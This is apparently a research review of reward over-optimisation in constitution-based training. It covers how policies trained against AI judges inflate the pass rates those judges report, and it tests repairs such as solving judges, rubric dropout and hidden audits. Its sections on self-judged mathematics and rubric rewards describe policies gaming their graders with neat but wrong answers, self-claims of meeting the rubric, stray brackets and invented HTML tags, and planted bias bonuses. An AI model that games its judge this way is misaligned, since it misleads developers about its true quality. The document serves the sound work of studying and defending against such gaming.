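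Sharpening works only if the ratings track quality and the model produces good answers often enough for sampling to find them. If 1% of a model's answers to a prompt are good, 50 samples have a 39% chance of including at least one good answer. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can reduce this dependence on the starting model by deliberately exploring new answers, but exploration can't correct errors in the ratings.

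### When writer and judge misread the same principle

A constitution does bring in outside information, but the model has to interpret it, and self-judging can't show whether that interpretation is right.

Suppose a constitution includes a principle of respecting users' autonomy, and the model interprets this as never questioning their plans. A user mentions a plan to stop taking a prescribed heart medicine, and the model wishes them well. The same model, acting as judge, scores this reply above one that accepts the decision is the user's but explains the danger. Training then makes the uncritical reply more common while the average score rises.

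A judge whose errors were independent of the policy's would catch most of the policy's misreadings. Suppose the policy misreads a principle on 10% of prompts. An independent judge that wrongly approves 10% of those answers approves the error on 1% of prompts, while a judge that shares the misreading approves it on all 10%. Filtering with a judge that shares the misreading can even make the policy worse. If 40% of the policy's answers follow the intended meaning, and the judge accepts 20% of those but 90% of the others, only 13% of the accepted answers follow it.

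Some direct evidence suggests that models can judge values better than they act on them, since most of the benefit of Anthropic's ethical-advice training came from Claude reviewing its own drafts. But the tests involved easy cases such as blackmail, which any reasonable reading of the constitution forbids. The closest documented case of a judge and the model it grades misreading the constitution in the same way is Gemma 3 12B, which tended to rank sycophantic answers higher despite the constitution.

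Judges also seem more biased on values than on facts. Li and colleagues found more leakage in judgements of fairness than of completeness, and the least on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found stronger self-preference on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. Self-preference was also stronger on criteria that describe a fault to avoid, which is a concern for constitutions that rely on prohibitions. However, the HealthBench study used a majority vote of other models as its reference, so a judge that correctly disagreed with the majority would have looked biased.

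A model retrained on a revised constitution may write answers that fit the new version and still approve answers that fit only the old one. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but confirmed both the old and the new one as correct. The training data didn't include any statement that the old version was wrong. The experiment didn't cover principles, which may not work the same way.

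Judges from other companies help only if they don't share the mistake, and models trained on similar text may well share it. A more direct check is to write pairs of answers that two plausible readings of a principle would rank differently, and ask the people who wrote the principle to label the pairs. In the medicine example, a judge that prefers the uncritical answer has misread the principle, even if every other model agrees with it.

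## What happens when training pushes against the judge

Mistakes by the judge that are harmless on ordinary answers can do serious damage during training. If the judge occasionally overrates a kind of answer, training can teach the model to give that kind of answer habitually, as happened with the stock phrases of comfort in the 2022 policies. Over-optimisation begins when raising the measured reward lowers the quality it was meant to measure.

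### True quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from the GPT-3 series. Human ratings were too expensive, so they replaced human raters with a preference model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller preference models on those labels. They then used PPO to train a policy against one of the smaller models. The large model also scored the policy's answers, but those scores were not used in training.

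The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the large model's score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted to each setting, and this β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, quality peaks at a divergence of about 20 and returns to its starting level at about 148. For any α and β, the second divergence is about 7.4 times the first.

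Independent, normally distributed noise in the small model's scores can't produce the fall. If each score is true quality plus such noise, and the noise has the same variance as true quality, answers rated 2 points higher are truly better by 1 point on average. The gain shrinks but never reverses. The fall therefore suggests systematic errors, or noise with more extreme values.

Larger preference models and more labels both helped. A larger policy started from a higher score but peaked at almost the same divergence.

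DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate preference model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to the win rates of DPO and similar methods, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes over the data and then dropped sharply.

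### Self-judged answers to school mathematics

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied a policy that judges itself on GSM8K, where every answer is a number. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training problem and scored them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then trained the model with DPO for two rounds on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. A hidden audit checked the results against correct answers that neither the judge nor the training used.

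On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs. The share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. A developer who relied on the judge would have believed the model was right 94% of the time.

When the preference labels came from correct answers instead of the judge, the same DPO procedure raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points and didn't inflate the judge's verdicts, so the judge caused the inflation, not DPO. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training contained arithmetic errors but no crude tricks, and they were neatly laid out and shorter than before.

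#### Why the gap can't exceed one minus accuracy

Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *t* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The pass rate is

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t)$$

The gap is at most 1 − *a*, because the share *f* is at most 1 and the last term can only reduce the gap. Before training, *a* was 0.209, *t* was 0.964 and *f* was 0.651, which gives the pass rate of 0.716 and a gap of 0.507. At that accuracy, the gap could be at most 0.791, and training raised it to 0.735.

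This bound holds for any judge, because a judge can accept at most 100% of the answers, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The version that uses accuracy before training could fail only if training lowered accuracy. The experiment's contribution is to show that training came close to the limit.

Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and making it return a short structured answer, so that it would make many mistakes on problems whose answers are easy to check. The gap was much smaller when accuracy was high.

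| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, questions about common misconceptions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The headline gap therefore comes from a handicapped model, and a capable model on easy problems has little room for a similar gap. But hard tasks create the same conditions without a handicap. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning freely, solved about 30% of a set of programming problems and accepted 44.5% of its own wrong programs before any training. A constitution can also create these conditions. If a policy misreads a principle on health questions, it is almost always wrong on them, however well it does elsewhere, so the possible gap on those questions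 is close to 1.

#### A panel from three model families

The obvious remedy is to add judges from other developers. Zhou had several models score the policy's wrong answers from before and after training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
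| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Self-preference can't explain this, since Llama and Gemma also became easier to fool. If the three panel members had made mistakes independently, about 47% of the wrong answers would have fooled all three after training. In fact 55% did, barely below the share that Llama accepted alone. These figures are from the mildest of the three runs. Across all three runs, the panel's average was 65%.

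Training against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. Zhou attributes this to every judge responding to how plausible an answer looks. If an answer becomes more plausible without becoming correct, all the judges are more likely to accept it, and no rule for combining their votes can prevent that.

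### A judge that answers first

Telling the judge to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain didn't help much, as it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write "My answer:" and its own result before comparing, and counted the policy's answer as correct only if the two matched. The false acceptance rate fell to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was still in the prompt. This test covered only 128 problems, so 1.2% means the judge accepted about one wrong answer. On the full test set, a judge that solved the problems without seeing the policy's answers had nearly the same false acceptance rate and accepted 97% of correct answers.

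A judge that solves a problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems, so if it worked independently, it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. It accepted 71.9% when instructed to recompute the solution, which shows that the answer it was judging influenced its own solution.

When used as a training reward, the solving judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This prevented false progress, but accuracy stayed flat. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as the policy. Ordinary self-judging inflated the pass rate in three of five runs, while Qwen3-4B as a solving judge kept false acceptances near 0.5% in all three of its runs. In that comparison, the solving judge could write 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge only 256, so some of the benefit may come from the extra room to reason.

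The repair also works only if the judge can do the task itself. In a programming test, Zhou selected the program the judge rated highest out of 16 and measured how much the judge's verdicts overstated the share of selected programs that worked. Having the judge solve the problem first reduced the overstatement from 0.378 to 0.227 for Qwen3-8B, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

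#### Principles have no answer to match

Two replies can respect a user's autonomy equally well with almost no wording in common, so a judge can't write its own reply and check for a match. Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work and suggests committing to a rubric instead of a reply. For the user who plans to stop taking heart medicine, the judge could decide, before reading the policy's reply, that a good reply must explain the danger and leave the decision to the user.

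This would stop a persuasive reply from changing the standard, but the judge must still read the reply to check whether it explains the danger, and it might accept a vague warning. The judge may also commit to the wrong standard. If it shares the policy's misreading of autonomy, it will write that misreading into its criteria.

### Rewarding the majority answer

When the policy is the judge, rewarding answers that match the judge's answer amounts to rewarding self-agreement. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) does this explicitly by sampling a group of answers to a problem from the policy and rewarding those that match the most common answer.

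Suppose the policy gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. In groups of five samples, the wrong answer wins the majority vote 68% of the time. Once training has raised its share to 80%, it wins 94% of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under such a reward the probability of the leading answer approaches 1, whether or not it is correct.

This can still help at first, because the most common answer is often right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that majority-vote training initially matched training on correct answers, then collapsed, with accuracy falling while the reward kept rising. The same happened with every method tested that based its reward on the model's own confidence or consistency. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports the same collapse and proposes stopping early or ordering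 the training problems by difficulty, but calls these fixes preliminary. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems, where developers also have the fewest correct answers to check against.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how large a bonus for rare answers must be to prevent the collapse. In their simplified model of GRPO with groups of *G* answers, the bonus needs a weight above

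$$\frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

if the pipeline adds it to the reward before dividing by the group's standard deviation. For groups of 16, that is about 0.37. A bonus added after the division needs two to three times as much weight.

In a test on competition mathematics, a bonus added before the division prevented the collapse. The model then solved more problems when given 32 tries but fewer when given one. A bonus that treats all answers alike can't change which answer is most common. It keeps the correct answer among the samples, but something else has to pick it out. For a question about principles, that would have to be a person or a better judge, since more votes from the same model would favour the same reading.

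### Rubric rewards under weak and strong judges

For open-ended tasks, the closest equivalent to having the judge answer first is giving it a rubric, which commits it to its criteria in advance. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well such criteria hold up under GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and others used GPT-OSS-120B. Both judges were compared with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

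Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These shares cover only newly credited criteria. Some of the rise could occur without exploitation, because random changes of verdict make up more of the newly credited criteria as real improvement slows. But the weak judge's scores also kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge improved until the end of training. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the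 weak medical judge in the same way.

The wrong credits were split almost evenly among three types. Suppose, for example, that a criterion requires the answer to say that stopping a heart medicine suddenly is dangerous and to recommend calling a doctor.

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36%).** The answer recommends calling a doctor but doesn't mention the danger.
- **Treating something implied as stated (35%).** The answer says to be careful with heart medicines, and the judge infers the warning.
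- **Loose matching (29%).** The answer discusses the side effects of the medicine, which is the right topic but a different claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were almost the same. Constitution writers should be able to reduce the first type with little effort by splitting compound criteria into single requirements.

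A policy's answers can also include claims that they meet the rubric. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), these claims became more common, even when the derivation or explanation was missing. The rubric score was 0.83, but a judge instructed to watch for such shortcuts gave the same answers 0.42. By step 600, all eight answers had full marks in 41% of groups, so the rubric score gave GRPO no training signal in those groups.

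#### What a stronger judge did not fix

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the original model with the medical policy trained using the strong judge. When given the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

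The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. A long answer that mentions everything can score well even if some of it is false. A constitution with many prohibitions would be more balanced, but nobody can list every way an answer can be bad. A better judge can't fix a flaw in the reward itself, whether it's in these rubrics or in QA-LIGN's bonus for improving on a bad draft.

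Weaker policies can also learn to fool stronger judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), judges that reason before scoring produced better policies, but with enough training, Llama 3.1 8B learned patterns that fooled GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1.

#### A warning signal in the log-probabilities

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal in the policy itself. The policy answers each test prompt ten times with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then measure how probable those answers are without the rubric:

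$$\Delta = \text{average}\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

with the average taken per token. If the tokens have an average log-probability of −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, Δ is −0.3. As Δ approaches zero, the policy is learning to answer as if it had the rubric when it doesn't.

In all four main runs, Δ closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so with the weak judge it never indicated when to stop. The same test would be easy to run with a constitution in the prompt, but if the policy misunderstood a principle, the test would probably miss it, because the answers given with the constitution would contain the same misunderstanding.

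### What the repairs achieve

#### Rubric dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) hide a random part of the rubric at each training step. The judge scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. Because the criteria change between steps, no single trick earns a reward every time. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the results on separate benchmarks. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

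| Benchmark and training | Best score during training | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard, half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA, half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have scored ten points above dropout's late average. But finding that peak requires a trustworthy grader, and Claude cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Dropout and early stopping also work together.

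Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best on the medical questions, and dropping 60% did worse than dropping none. Dropping similarly worded criteria together helped further, because a near-duplicate left in the rubric would keep rewarding the same trick. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than leaving the rubric alone, possibly because the policy was gaming those criteria. A developer using a constitution would want to exempt its absolute limits from dropout, since violations would otherwise go unpunished on some steps.

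#### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests each rubric for flaws before a policy can exploit them. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, such as one that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A separate judge confirms the fault, and another model revises the rubric until the bad answer loses marks. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

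The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. GRPO with the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The researchers didn't track true quality during training, so these results are only indirect evidence that the rubrics resist exploitation. The method also depends on a judge to confirm each fault, so it will miss faults the judge doesn't recognise.

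#### Limits on drift

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve true quality at any given divergence. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Limiting drift can still prevent a training run from failing. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO. The judge was the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and its prompt included the correct answer.

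| Reward and limit | Accuracy, 0.5B policy | Accuracy, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no limit | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Program that checks answers, no limit | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Without a limit, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. This worked even though the judge's prompt contained the correct answer, which suggests that the judge must also be made to use that answer, as Zhou's was.

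Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients. This steers training away from narrow peaks, where a small change to the policy would change the reward a lot. Exploits often sit on such peaks, but Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could instead favour a wide region where the reward is wrong. A judge that misreads a principle may create such a region, since it would reward every reply that fits the misreading, however phrased.

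#### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping is the easiest fix, but it only works if the developer has a signal other than the one training optimises. For DPO, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss produced a worse model than necessary, according to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*.

Short trial runs can also miss the problem, because a policy may train for hundreds of steps before it exploits a bias in the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge and used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on instruction-following. The policy began to exploit a bonus for certain words at about step 116, one for a certain format at step 301 and one for praising itself at step 478. It never learned to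 exploit a bonus for blessing the reader. It tended to exploit a bias sooner when the rewarded feature often appeared in good answers anyway.

A hidden audit is the most direct signal. To audit adherence to principles, people would have to grade some of the policy's new answers at each checkpoint against requirements the constitution's writers set in advance. An audit needs far fewer human labels than training does.

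### How exposed PPO, DPO and GRPO are

Because PPO and GRPO keep sampling new answers, they can find and reinforce mistakes that no one anticipated. A preference model, as in the 2022 recipe, adds its own errors to the judge's. Scoring with the judge directly, as GRPO often does, removes those added errors but lets any new answer trigger the judge's own. GRPO also divides each answer's lead over the group average by the spread of the group's scores, which can magnify a small undeserved lead.

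A single round of DPO can't search for new exploits because its preference pairs are fixed, but it can still exaggerate a pattern in the labels. Repeated rounds make that search possible again, which was enough to produce the gap in Zhou's experiment.

The few direct comparisons measure something else. Ackermann and colleagues trained summarisation models with DPO and GRPO on preferences from one reference preference model, which also judged the results. Both methods used a KL penalty.

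| Policy | DPO win rate | GRPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 62.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.5% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.6% | 82.5% |

GRPO did better each time, so its greater exposure to the reward model's mistakes didn't cancel out its advantages here. But final win rates don't show which method starts to decline first, or how fast. *AgentArk* (2026) compared PPO and GRPO under the same fixed reward model and found accuracies within about one percentage point, but it didn't track over-optimisation either.

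None of these experiments ran PPO, DPO and GRPO against the same constitutional judge while a hidden audit measured true quality. In such a test, plotting the audit's score against the judge's would compare the methods more fairly than matching them on KL divergence, because equal divergence doesn't mean equal pressure on the judge. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more divergence to get the same improvement as picking the best of many samples.
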